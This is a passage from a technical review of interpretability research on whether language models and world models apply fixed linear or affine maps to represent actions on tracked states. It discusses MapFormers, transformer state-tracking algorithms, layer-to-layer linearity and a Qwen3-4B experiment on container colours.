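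*Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Chung, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a 10 × 10 grid whose four moves are built as rotations that give the same result in any order. The model encodes each state and each move as a list of complex numbers of size 1, and makes a move by multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Multiplying by such a number rotates a plane, so every move has an exact inverse. Training also penalises the model when opposite moves fail to cancel. After training on 80% of the combinations of state and move, the model predicted the correct next state for 87.5% of the others. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same data reached at most 1.25%.

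Even so, its errors accumulate. The model's accuracy was 74.6% after five moves, 34.6% after twenty and 1.8% after a hundred. Rotations do not enlarge an existing error, but slight inaccuracies in the learned moves add up, so exact algebra doesn't guarantee accurate predictions over many moves. Replacing the prediction every two moves with the nearest state from a list of possible states raised the accuracy after a hundred moves to 38.6%, so part of the improvement comes from this correction.

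### MapFormers

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) applies the same idea to a transformer. Standard transformers often encode a token's position in the text by rotating the vectors that attention compares through a fixed angle per token. *MapFormers* lets the angle depend on the token, so that "left" can rotate the vectors one way and "right" the other. Because rotations in the same planes commute, the model can add up the angles of all earlier tokens in parallel instead of multiplying matrices one after another.

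One test of this used walks through a grid. The input alternates between moves and the objects found at each location, without marking which tokens are moves. Since the objects are random, the model can reliably predict one only when the walk returns to a place it has visited, so it has to keep track of where it is. After training on sequences of length 128, one-layer MapFormers scored between 99% and 100% on longer walks through a larger, emptier grid. A four-layer transformer with standard rotations scored 68%. The MapFormers learned to assign opposite rotations to opposite moves, and almost no rotation to objects. A variant that could represent movement along only one dimension failed in two dimensions, as expected if the rotations track position.

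These rotations act on the vectors that attention compares or on a separate position code, not directly on the residual stream, so an affine map fitted to the residual stream could miss them even though the model follows the algebra closely. The design also lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 19.14 to 18.79. But preliminary grammar tests showed no clear improvement, so it's unclear what the rotations contribute on ordinary text. MapFormers can also learn actions that do not commute, but then they must process them one at a time.

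### A million steps after training on eight

*A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026), a preprint from the company Attractor Dynamics, reports the longest accurate chains. The model must track two sets of three objects as a sequence of actions, drawn from four possible ones, rearranges them. Each set has six possible orders, which makes 36 states, and actions within a set do not all commute. Lee trained a recurrent model on sequences of eight actions and kept two pairs of consecutive actions out of training. Every test sequence contained both pairs, so the model could not succeed just by memorising what each pair does.

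The model gave the correct final state for all 250 test sequences of 1,048,576 actions. The result was the same when the actions in each held-out pair did not commute. Other recurrent and simpler models with a similar readout stayed near chance (one in 36).

The preprint does not disclose how the model constructs its internal state, so outsiders can't check how it keeps errors from accumulating. The model's success depends on hard projection, which replaces the continuous state with the nearest of the 36 valid arrangements. With a softer version that blends the arrangements, accuracy on the final state at this length fell to zero. Training also gave the model information about individual actions and about how many repetitions of each action return to the start. None of the comparison models was a transformer, and those with the similar readout did not receive this extra information. The result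 shows that a model can learn to compose actions almost without error when its designer supplies the group and supervises the individual actions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model would find the group by itself.

### Translations that nobody asked for

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a model with less built-in structure. The model compresses each image of a scene into a vector z, predicts the next vector from z and an action, and infers the action from the vectors before and after it. This last task, called inverse dynamics, prevents the model from giving every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial but remove all information about the action.

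In the simplest test, the image shows a dot and each action shifts it. The vectors have 64 dimensions, but almost all their variation lay in two, which formed a near-copy of the dot's map of positions. Each action added roughly the same vector wherever the dot was:

g_a(z) ≈ z + ρ(a),

where g_a is the model's prediction for action a and ρ(a) is the vector for that action. Nothing in the training objective requires translations. However, the dot itself moves by addition, and the simplest way to make actions recoverable is to store them in the difference between two vectors. In such a world, a translation is the easiest solution to find, and the experiment does not test whether setters or swaps would produce equally simple maps.

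Ivashkov and colleagues also prove that actions compose exactly if one-step prediction is exact for every observation. The model encodes an image, predicts the result of action 1, and then uses that prediction to predict the result of action 2. If the first prediction is exact, it equals the encoding of the real image after action 1, so the second prediction is exact too. The proof does not assume linearity, so successful composition on its own is no evidence for a linear map. The proof does not apply when predictions are only approximate.

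The geometry was different for a robot arm with two joints. A joint angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so no continuous map can place all the angles on a line without putting two different angles at the same point. The model appears to store each angle as a point on a circle, using two coordinates per joint. The second coordinate removes the jump, so turning a joint by a fixed angle becomes a rotation, which is linear.

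### Adding coordinates until the rule is linear

The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the general version of this idea in 1931. Instead of following a state x under a rule F, one follows measurements of it, that is, functions g(x). The rule turns the measurement g(x) into g(F(x)), and this operation on measurements is always linear, however non-linear F is, because the sum of two measurements turns into the sum of their results. In the earlier counter with activation (k, k³), "add one" was not affine because k² was missing. With k² as a third coordinate, the new values are

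k + 1, k² + 2k + 1 and k³ + 3k² + 3k + 1,

which are all sums of multiples of the three coordinates and a constant. The belief update works similarly. The probability of state 1 on its own follows a curved rule, but the two unscaled weights follow a linear one. Often, though, no finite list is enough. If the rule squares x, predicting x needs x² as a coordinate, predicting x² needs x⁴, and so on without end.

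With enough added coordinates, a linear map can fit almost anything, as an affine map can in many dimensions. For example, giving a counter one coordinate per value makes even a random shuffle of its values linear. Added coordinates are therefore informative only if researchers choose them without using the held-out states and the resulting maps predict those states. Even then, the researchers may have found a useful description that the model doesn't use. The model may also already compute the needed coordinates, in which case an affine map on the raw activations would work without adding any.

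### From possible to actual

When a model built or trained for a particular algebra succeeds, it shows that such a solution is possible, but not that ordinary language models use it. Rotations help MapFormers because their designers built rotations into them, and Lee's model starts with the 36 valid states. When Yang wrote the orderings of five objects as permutation matrices, affine maps passed every test, but in ordinary transformers trained on those orderings, Yang found none that worked on held-out states.

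The belief-state results partly answer this objection. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without training the language models further. Late in the strings, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. Replacing the belief part of an activation with one for an unrelated belief made predictions substantially worse, while interventions that kept the correct belief left predictions about as good as before. So language models can form this geometry without special training, at least for artificial strings built from two or three distinct letters.

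Text that resembles ordinary prose gives a weaker result. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable, which moved among eight states arranged in a ring, shifted the model's activations at every token. A small transformer trained on this text represented the belief about the hidden state with an R² of 0.49. A transformer trained on text in which the variable jumped between states at random reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current state by its effect on the words, and only about 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how the state changes.

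Reading the belief linearly at each token also doesn't show how the model computed it. The model may update the previous belief or compute a new one from the whole text each time. The attention heads that Piotrowski and colleagues studied compute a new one, adding up corrections from all earlier tokens at every position, even though the totals follow a step-by-step rule.

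## The case that there is no step-by-step map to find

A sceptic can reject the assumption, shared by the arguments so far, that a language model holds a state and an action changes it. When an action is added to the text, the model computes new activations for the added tokens instead of applying the action to an existing activation. The architecture does not make these new activations a linear function of the old ones, and a transformer can find the final state of a sequence without computing every state in between.

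### What addition does not guarantee

The case for linearity began with the architecture, in which each activation is a sum of what earlier layers contributed. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this is no reason to expect linear effects. One can also write a network without residual connections as such a sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on the others. So if the sum made transformers linear, it would make every neural network linear.

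The contributions also depend on each other. Suppose the residual stream is a single number h and the next layer adds max(0, h) to it. If h is −3, adding 2 to h raises the layer's output from −3 to −1, a change of 2. If h is 1, adding 2 raises the output from 2 to 6, a change of 4. In a real transformer, the non-linearity comes mainly from the MLPs and from normalisation steps that rescale vectors. Attention adds to it by drawing on other tokens. A vector added at one layer therefore has no guaranteed effect several layers later. A layer whose first step is a matrix multiplication does not necessarily "read linearly" either, since the steps that follow can compute complicated functions.

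Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often changes a model's behaviour as intended, and he suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that rely on additive information. He argues that researchers should judge such methods by their results and not appeal to the architecture. The successful edits to Othello-GPT are such results, so his argument does not count against them, but an action map still needs evidence of its own.

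### Nearly linear from layer to layer

Layers behave more linearly than their design requires. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) ran the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B on 100 exam questions in each of 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted a single matrix to predict every layer's activation from the previous layer's. The average error was 18.4% of the size of the activation.

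This is less impressive than it sounds, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. On five of the subjects, the matrix had an error of 19.0%, while predicting no change had an error of 24.5%, so the relative error would be roughly 0.78. Kayal and Dashti describe no held-out questions for this test, although they limited the matrix to rank 100, which leaves less room for overfitting. Each prediction starts from a real activation and covers one layer, so errors cannot build up.

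The matrix explains about 99% of the variance in most of the middle layers, 73% at the last layer and none at the first. The pattern is similar in six other models. A more flexible, non-linear method did worse than the matrix, with an error of at least 64%. It also did much worse than predicting no change, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a good non-linear map would beat a linear one.

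Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted affine maps from a token's activation at one layer to the same token's activation one or more layers later. They scored the predictions on individual features, which are directions that a separate network had identified as meaningful. Over one or four layers, the maps predicted many features almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.95. Over longer distances they generally did worse, and the estimated number of dimensions that the model carries forward linearly fell from 2,198 over one layer to 1,291 over ten.

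Szablewski and Masiak also put the predicted activations back into the model at five of 256 token positions. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy in predicting text with the loss from setting the same activations to zero. Predictions across fewer than five layers caused less than 1.2% of the loss that zeroing did, and predictions across ten layers caused 7.1%. So the affine maps preserve most of what the model needs to predict ordinary text. Szablewski and Masiak tested only one model, and they do not claim that the whole network is linear.

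*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* reports that a linear system can reproduce a model's output almost exactly for a given text, but the system has to be recomputed for every text. This result sounds stronger but is less relevant, because an action map has to use one matrix for all texts. The function x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, has the same limitation. It multiplies 2 by about 0.88 and −2 by about 0.12. Holding the factor fixed makes the function linear, but each input needs its own factor.

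### Why depth does not settle actions

Unlike an action map, a map between layers compares two activations from one reading of one text. To see how the two kinds of map are related, suppose that one invertible matrix M carried every activation from one layer to the next. If an action had the affine effect h′ = Wh + b at the lower layer, then at the upper layer

Mh′ = (MWM⁻¹)(Mh) + Mb,

which is affine too. If the effect was not affine at the lower layer, it would not be affine at the upper one either. Linear layers would therefore pass on whatever relation already existed between the two texts, without making it any more linear.

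Maps between layers at a single token leave out attention to earlier tokens, which is where the relation most likely arises. Suppose that both prompts about the cup end with the word "is". Before the first layer, the last token's vector represents only this word, whatever colour the cup is. Information about the colour can reach the last token only through attention to earlier tokens, which are not inputs to a map that uses the last token alone. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their method may miss information that moves between tokens. A matrix could explain 99% of the variance from layer to layer and still fail to predict the small part of the activation that carries the colour.

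### Finding a state without stepping through

A transformer processes all tokens in parallel, so a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens only through the layers below. If the model computed each state from the previous one, every action would take at least one more layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer's depth limits how long it can track a state, and that a state becomes harder to use as its representation moves into deeper layers.

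Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers handle this limit. They trained models to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. If it used one layer per rearrangement, it could track only the first 12.

A model could instead combine the actions before applying them. For example, three objects might start in the order ABC and go through four actions: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two again, and move the last object to the front. Applying the actions one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and ACB.

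In what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, each token starts with its own action. At the first layer, the model combines each token's action with the previous token's. At the second layer, it combines each result with the result from two tokens back. The table shows what each token's stored action would do to ABC.

| Token's action | Its own action | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
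|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap first two | BAC | BAC | BAC |
| 2. Swap last two | ACB | BCA | BCA |
| 3. Swap first two | BAC | CAB | CBA |
| 4. Last to front | CAB | CBA | ACB |

After layer 1, token 4 stores the combined effect of actions 3 and 4, which is to swap the first and last objects. At layer 2, token 4 applies this to BCA, the result of actions 1 and 2, and gets ACB. The last column contains the correct state after every action, but the model computes the fourth state without using the third, CBA. Both appear at layer 2. Because the number of actions combined doubles at every layer, seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

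This works because the grouping of actions does not matter. Combining actions 1 and 2, combining actions 3 and 4, and then combining the two results has the same effect as doing all four in sequence. The order of the actions still matters, and the algorithm preserves it. Until the last combination, though, a token stores an operation on an unknown starting arrangement rather than a state of the world.

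Li and colleagues call the other algorithm they found the parity-associative algorithm. It first computes parity, which is whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, so the example contains 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 swaps, an odd number. An odd number of swaps can turn ABC only into BAC, ACB or CBA, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. Since parity depends only on a count, the model can compute it for the whole sequence within a few layers. The model then uses something like the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining orders.

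The evidence comes from probes and from activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see which ones affect the prediction. The length of the sequences whose states linear probes could recover grew roughly exponentially with depth, as doubling predicts. Patching showed a matching pattern, in which the stretch at the start of the sequence that no longer affected the final prediction grew exponentially with depth. In some models, a probe could recover parity from early layers, and certain attention heads attended mainly to actions with an odd number of swaps. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Models that learned the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

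Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They caution that their tests can rule out algorithms but can't prove that a model uses a particular one. They also don't know whether models track situations in ordinary language the same way.

### When the order disappears

Actions can be combined in parallel without losing their order, but some transformers lose most of it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar tasks. One task used A₄, the twelve rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps. These twelve states fall into three classes of four. Over positions 17 to 100 of the task's sequences, a four-layer model predicted a state in the correct class 99.96% of the time, but it predicted the exact state only 24.98% of the time.

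Four positions can be divided into two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Every rearrangement in A₄ moves these three divisions around a cycle by zero, one or two places, and this number determines its class. Doing two rearrangements adds their numbers modulo 3. The class of the final state is therefore a sum that doesn't depend on the order of the actions, although the exact state does depend on it.

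Within the correct class, the model's predictions were close to uniform. Zhang and Li also trained linear probes on the activations of their A₄ models. In the last layer, the probes recovered the class more than 99.9% of the time but told its four members apart with only 24.85% accuracy, about the 25% expected from guessing. A non-linear probe might still distinguish the members better.

The researchers then shuffled the actions leading up to each prediction and compared the model's outputs before and after. They tested 28 models on seven tasks, using action sequences too long for the model to name exact states. The outputs differed by an average of 0.0012 to 0.0163 bits, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, so the models behaved almost as if they had only counted the actions.

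This also explains the score of about 25%. Changing the order of two actions can change the final state, but a model that ignores order must give the same answer for both orders. For A₄, such reorderings connect all four members of a class. Zhang and Li prove that when actions are drawn uniformly at random from any finite set of reversible actions, the best possible accuracy for a model that ignores order approaches one divided by the class size as sequences get longer. For A₄ the limit is 25%, and they estimate that the best accuracy after 17 actions is about 25.02%.

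Transformers do not always lose information about order, and whether they do seems to depend heavily on the training data and settings. Li and colleagues' models predicted exact states for sequences up to about their training length. Zhang and Li found a transformer that retained some information about order when its inputs contained only rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. In another task, restricting the available actions allowed transformers to name more than 98% of states exactly. Small differences after shuffling also do not prove that a model ignores order completely.

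Suppose, though, that a model's activations depend only on which actions the text contains, apart from a trace of the latest token. The natural endpoint is then the same for "x, then y" as for "y, then x". If the action maps are accurate, they must satisfy

A_y(A_x(h)) = A_x(A_y(h))

for every activation h that the model reaches. A representation that has lost the order can support only maps that commute there.

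Such maps could appear to work very well. If the three A₄ classes sat at the corners of a triangle, every action would rotate the triangle by 0, 120 or 240 degrees. These rotations would predict unseen endpoints, compose without error and be invertible, but they would represent only a count modulo 3, not the arrangement of the four objects. Comparing them with the model's own endpoints would not reveal this, because those endpoints don't preserve the order of the actions either. A commutator test therefore also needs the true states as a reference.

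Recurrent networks, which compute each state from the previous one by design, gave a different result. Zhang and Li trained six of them on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. During training, all six went through a stage at which they distinguished 20 classes of three states each. In four of the networks, the average activations of these classes lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each action rotated the dodecahedron, and composing the rotations fitted for two actions gave approximately the rotation for doing both. Rotations about different axes generally do not commute, so the result depends on the order of the actions. These rotations describe only the class averages, and individual activations follow them less closely.

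### Boxes described in English

The sceptical view is more relevant to the cup if it also holds for pretrained models reading ordinary sentences. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what each box contains, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

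Linear probes trained on CodeLlama-13B's activation at the last word could tell whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The activation thus contained the answer to the question, but no complete, linearly readable record of which box held each object.

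The model also did not seem to build the answer one instruction at a time. If it had, a box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read at earlier layers, and they were not. Probes also could not read a box's updated contents from the activations at the words of the instruction that changed them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from the whole text in parallel, and only after the question has specified a box. To remove an object, it attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name for every box. This mechanism should cause specific mistakes, and the researchers found them in the model's answers.

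On this account, an action map fitted at the end of an instruction may have no updated state to predict. The map could still have a low relative error by predicting the rest of the activation. The cup example raises a similar worry, because a model can answer "blue" by looking up the latest sentence about filling that cup, without representing that the cup was red or updating anything.

Older models show a related failure. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1B on sequences of abstract states and actions, such as "Take action M, go to state b". Patching indicated that information about the action was not reaching the final token, although the next state depends on the action. The researchers attribute the models' correct answers mostly to pattern matching.

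Tang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those on permutations because their instructions name the object and the box, so the model can look up the answer. In a sequence of permutations, the final order usually appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to compute it.

### A correct summary of a different computation

An action map can be accurate even if the model never carries out the update it describes. A shopper can add up a bill item by item or in pairs, and either way each running total equals the previous one plus the next price. The sums in Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer transformers are similar. In the table of four rearrangements, the last column follows the step-by-step rule exactly, although token 4 never uses token 3's result. A map from one final activation to the next could therefore give correct predictions, even when chained or run backwards.

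Whether that map is affine depends on how the states are arranged. In the final layers of their parity-associative models for three objects, Li and colleagues found the six orders at the corners of a triangular prism, with the three even orders on one triangle and the three odd orders on the other. In an ideal prism, the edges joining the two triangles are parallel and equally long, and an affine map preserves both properties. All six actions can therefore be affine only if each one sends joined orders to joined orders. They do this if the edges join orders that differ by exchanging the names of two objects, such as A and B, but not if the edges join orders that differ by a swap of the first two positions. Of the six ways to pair even orders with odd ones, three meet the condition. Li and colleagues found no consistent pairing across models, so an affine map might exist in one model and not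 in another that does the same task equally well.

At earlier layers, there may be no map of any kind from one token's activation to the next. After layer 1 in the table, token 3 stores CAB, the result of swapping the last two objects and then the first two. It would also store CAB if action 2 had moved the last object to the front and action 3 had done nothing. But token 4 would then store CAB instead of CBA, even though action 4 is the same. In the idealised algorithm, where each new combination replaces the old entry, no function of token 3's activation can therefore give the correct entry for token 4 in both cases.

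An intervention can test whether a model computes with an action map or the map only summarizes its activations. If the model updates its state step by step, replacing the state at token 3 should change the prediction at token 4. In the associative algorithm, replacing token 3's final activation has no effect on token 4, even if an action map accurately predicts token 4's activation from token 3's.

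## Does one map per action predict unseen next states?

The most direct test of whether accurate action maps exist in a pretrained language model is Yang's preprint of August 2026.

The preprint has one author, Yang, at Zhejiang University, and has not been peer reviewed. OpenAI Codex, an AI coding system, helped to write the code, run the experiments, organise the evidence and draft the text. Yang checked the numbers with audit programs that share none of the code for fitting and scoring. Such audits can catch programming errors, but they are part of the same project and can't replace a replication by another group. Yang also set the thresholds for success before each formal test, so that test's results couldn't influence them, although they are still one researcher's choice.

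The language-model results come from one checkpoint of Qwen3-4B, four of its 36 layers and one token per prompt. All the actions are setters. Yang generated the data three times, which shows whether a result depends on the particular prompts but not whether it holds for other models. The study also tests only affine maps and a few alternatives, so it could miss an operation that works across several tokens or layers, or that changes with the context.

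### Decoding, use and closure

Yang separates three claims. A state is decodable if a probe can read it from activations the probe was not trained on. The model uses the state if changing an activation in a state-specific way changes the output accordingly. Action maps have closure if they take held-out sources to their natural endpoints and still do so when chained.

Use and closure both require decodability, because without it there is no known state to follow. Given decodability, neither implies the other. A model may rely on a direction for "blue" even though no fixed map carries activations from before a fill to after it, and a map may be accurate at a layer where editing the state has no effect on the answer. Yang would call a map a "causally faithful reusable operator" only if it has closure and the model both uses the state and can do the task.

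At layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, a probe identified a container's state correctly 82.9% of the time, versus 20.8% for a probe trained on random labels. Interventions at that layer also changed the model's output in the expected direction. This left closure as the open question there. The simplest part of that question is whether a map can predict a single step from a source not used to fit it.

### A world where the answer is known

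A failed test could mean that the maps don't exist or that the test can't detect them. To check the test, Yang built a world in which every action is exactly affine. A state is one of the 120 orders of five objects, written as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column. Seven more numbers represent context, which the actions don't change. Yang embedded the grid and the context in a 64-dimensional space. Each of the ten actions swaps two objects, which is equivalent to multiplying the grid by a fixed matrix.

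Each of three rounds fitted the maps on 80 orders and tested them on the other 40 in new contexts. Predicting the held-out orders is possible because the orders overlap. Every row and column of a grid sums to 1, so the 120 grids span only 17 dimensions, and far fewer than 80 well-chosen orders would be enough to determine what a swap does to the rest. If each order had its own direction at right angles to the others, as the dial positions do, the 40 held-out orders would lie outside the span of the 80 used for fitting.

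The average one-step normalised error was about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is little more than rounding error. So when an affine rule exists, the test can find it and extend it to unseen states. The test also passed when Yang fitted the maps only on orders reached by an even number of swaps and tested them on the others.

Adding random noise to the endpoints did little harm. The error rose to 0.019 when the noise was a tenth as large as the signal, and to 0.153 when it was eight tenths as large. In both cases the error is about 0.19 times the noise, which is about what ordinary least squares should give. If all 80 orders appear in each of the eight contexts used for fitting, 640 pairs determine 24 unknowns for each output number, so the expected ratio of error to noise is about √(24/640), or 0.19.

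Yang then broke the assumption of a single affine map in two ways. One test bent the whole space with a smooth curved function, so that the actions were no longer exactly affine. Even at the strongest setting, the median one-step error was only 0.012, so the error is barely sensitive to mild curvature.

The other was to give the held-out data different coordinates. Suppose an action multiplies the activations used for fitting by W, and the held-out activations are the same ones multiplied by a rotation R. The action must then carry Rh to RWh, so the correct matrix for the held-out data is

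RWR⁻¹,

which equals W only if R and W commute. The action is still exactly linear in each set of data, but no single matrix works for both. At the strongest setting, the median error was 0.814, although a decoder still identified every state correctly.

Before running these checks, Yang required at least 24 of the 30 most distorted cases to cross at least one failure threshold. Only 23 did, so Yang describes the calibration as limited. Half of the 30 cases were curved, so at least eight of the 23 were too. Since the typical curved case had a tiny one-step error, some of these must have failed on another criterion, such as the inverse. For one-step prediction, missing the target by one case matters less than the difference between 0.012 and 0.814.

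Passing the test shows that an affine map is a good approximation for the activations tested, though the true rule may still be slightly curved. The effect of "fill with blue" could also be exactly affine for every container and still fail the test if the directions for colour differ between the containers used for fitting and those used for testing, so a failure does not show that the rule is curved. Yang notes that a mismatch in coordinates can produce errors in the range found in Qwen3-4B, although the two experiments measure error differently.

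### Containers in Qwen3-4B

The main experiment uses the five states and five setter actions of the cup example. Yang reads the activation at the final token of the prompt. Tang and colleagues' results on CodeLlama-13B support this choice, because that model combined the information about a box's contents only at the end, after the question had named the box.

For each action, Yang fitted a map on 500 pairs of activations from containers A to D, chose its settings on 100 pairs from container E, and tested it on 200 pairs from containers F and G. With five actions in each of three datasets, each method has 15 results, or cells.

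All five states and both sentence templates appear in all three parts of the data. A held-out source is therefore a new container in a newly generated text, but its state also appears in the other two parts, so this test is easier than one with unseen states.

Yang chose layer 28 in advance because it was the earliest sampled layer where the probe could read the state and an intervention changed the output. The table gives the average relative errors at that layer.

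| Prediction | How it works | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeats the starting activation | 1 |
| Translation | Adds the average displacement for the action | 0.917 |
| Affine map chosen by source state | Uses a separate map for each starting state | 0.569 |
| Kernel regression | Can follow a smooth curve through the data | 0.520 |
| Affine map | Uses one matrix and one added vector per action | 0.519 |
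| Affine map fitted within F and G | Uses other pairs from the test containers | 0.398 |

The affine map removes nearly half of the distance to the endpoint, while the translation removes very little. The matrix clearly matters, as one would expect for setters. But differences in the old colour alone can't easily explain the translation's large error. If the five states were all equally far apart, filling the containers that are not yet blue with blue would move the colour vector by √2 in suitable units. Subtracting the average displacement would leave an error of √(3/4), which is a relative error of 0.61. The observed relative error is 0.917, so much of the displacement probably varies between prompts for other reasons, such as the wording or the container's name, although very uneven spacing between the states could also raise the error.

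Flexible methods did no better than the single affine map. Kernel regression predicts from the most similar activations in the fitting data, so it can fit curves that an affine map would miss, but its error was practically the same. Separate maps for each starting state should help if "fill with blue" acts differently on red and green containers, but they made the error larger. Neither result rules out a nonlinear effect, because each separate map was fitted to only about a fifth of the pairs, and 500 examples are few for any flexible method in 2,560 dimensions.

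Fitting affine maps on some pairs from containers F and G and testing them on other pairs from the same containers cut the error to 0.398. Each map was fitted on only about 160 pairs, four fifths of the 200 available per action, but still had a lower error than maps fitted on 500 pairs from other containers. A shortage of data therefore can't fully explain the other maps' higher error. The 0.398 is a useful reference, but it doesn't measure prediction for unseen entities because the maps were fitted and tested on the same containers.

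Even within the same containers, two fifths of the displacement remained unpredicted. Some of this may be impossible to predict with any function of the starting activation, because the activation at the final token of the longer prompt can include information from earlier tokens that the starting activation lacks.

Yang compares the affine map with no change, an average translation and a random map, but not with a constant prediction. For a setter such as "fill with blue", this baseline would always predict the average activation after the action. It doesn't use the source activation, but it could still do fairly well if most activations after the action lie close together. Without this baseline, one can't tell how much of the affine map's advantage comes from carrying over information about the individual container and how much comes from predicting the average activation for blue containers.

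### What half a displacement means

At layer 28, the activation moved an average of 36 units between the two prompts. The map's relative error was 0.519, so a typical prediction lands about 19 units from the natural endpoint. The map accounts for roughly 73% of the squared displacement (1 − 0.519²), compared with roughly 16% for the translation and 84% for the map fitted within the test containers.

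The error would look much smaller as a percentage of the activation's length. The average activation at layer 28 had a length of 159 units, so the error was only about 12% of that. Kayal and Dashti's layer-to-layer error is a percentage of this kind. But by this measure, predicting no change would also have an error of only about 23% in the container experiment.

A relative error of one half combines errors in all 2,560 dimensions. These errors could lie mostly inside or mostly outside the few directions that represent colour, so we can't infer from it how accurately the map predicts colour. But the map can't replace running the model, because its prediction of the complete activation for a new container would miss by about half the distance that the action moves the activation.

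### The threshold of 0.50

Yang counted a one-step map as successful if its relative error was below 0.50. Only 4 of the 15 cells at layer 28 met this threshold, so by this criterion the data do not support the hypothesis. The result depends heavily on the threshold, because the 15 errors lie close together on both sides of it, with a standard deviation of 0.029. No cell would pass at 0.40, and all of them would pass at 0.58.

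A small change in the procedure was also enough for 14 of the 15 cells to pass. After choosing the settings, Yang refitted the maps on the fitting and validation data together, which lowered the average error to 0.474. The refit added 100 pairs per action and a fifth container, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The additional container may have helped more, since the maps fitted within F and G did so well with few pairs.

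The choice of test containers also affects the error. When Yang rotated the roles of all seven containers, the average error for unseen ones was 0.473. F and G may have been somewhat harder to predict than the others.

A mismatch between fitting and scoring seemed at first to be another explanation. Least squares minimises ‖A(h) − h′‖², so it concentrates on pairs where the absolute error is large. The relative error counts small displacements just as much as large ones. Yang therefore gave each pair a weight of

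1 / ‖h′ − h‖²,

so that the fit minimised the squared relative error. The weighting made little difference. On the original fitting data it lowered the average from 0.519 to 0.511, and after the refit it lowered it from 0.474 to 0.469. That was enough to bring the last cell below 0.50, but most of the improvement had come from the additional data.

Small displacements were still the hardest to predict in relative terms. Yang sorted the test pairs into five groups by how far the activation had moved. With the unweighted refit, the relative error was 0.558 for the group with the smallest displacements and 0.387 for the group with the largest. The average relative error therefore depends on the mix of small and large displacements in the data as well as on the quality of the maps.

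None of the refits used the test data, so their errors are fair estimates for new containers. But Yang designed this comparison after seeing the earlier results, so Yang rightly keeps the original verdict and treats the refits as descriptive. Under either verdict, a single affine map per action captures a good part of the change for containers not used to fit it, with an error of about 0.47 to 0.52 depending on the fitting data.

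Results were clearer at other layers, where the original procedure had an average error of 0.299 at layer 4, 0.347 at layer 16 and 0.549 at layer 36. At layers 4 and 16, all 15 cells had errors below 0.50. The early layers would count as having affine action maps if one-step prediction were the only criterion.

However, the low error at layer 4 depends on the wording. The error rose from 0.299 to 0.392 when Yang inserted 16 tokens of neutral text before the question. With 64 tokens it reached 0.434, and none of the three datasets had all five actions pass. Interventions at layers 4 and 16 also had no detectable effect on the output, so the experiment found no sign that the model uses the state where the maps are most accurate.

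### Changing the question instead of the state

A translation sometimes does better than this. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared activations for the same text or image under two different instructions, such as asking what topic a story is about and asking what emotion it expresses. In three language models and three models that also process images, they fitted one map from the final-token activations under the first instruction to those under the second, then tested the maps on texts and images not used in the fitting.

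Their score is the share of the squared distance between the two activations that a map removes. The container experiment's figures of 16% for the translation and 73% for the affine map are rough conversions to the same score. For a change of instruction, unlike in the container experiment, translations accounted for the largest share of the explained change, especially in early layers. The extra freedom of an affine map added the next largest share, and a small non-linear network added little more.

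The difference makes sense because a new question is the same whatever the story, so a fixed vector can capture more of its effect than of a setter's.

Even for instructions, a translation misses part of the effect because it moves all the activations together and keeps the distances between them. It cannot regroup the stories by emotion if the first question grouped them by topic. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the model's activation at one layer with the mapped one and let the model continue. Translations pushed the answers towards the second question, but affine maps pushed them further and were the first to come close to the grouping that the second question produces.

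This is evidence that one affine map can describe much of a change between two prompts. But the test is easier than Yang's main one, because the held-out texts come from the same datasets as the texts used for fitting. It is more like fitting and testing within containers F and G. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps transferred only partly to other datasets.

### Predicting the next state from a description

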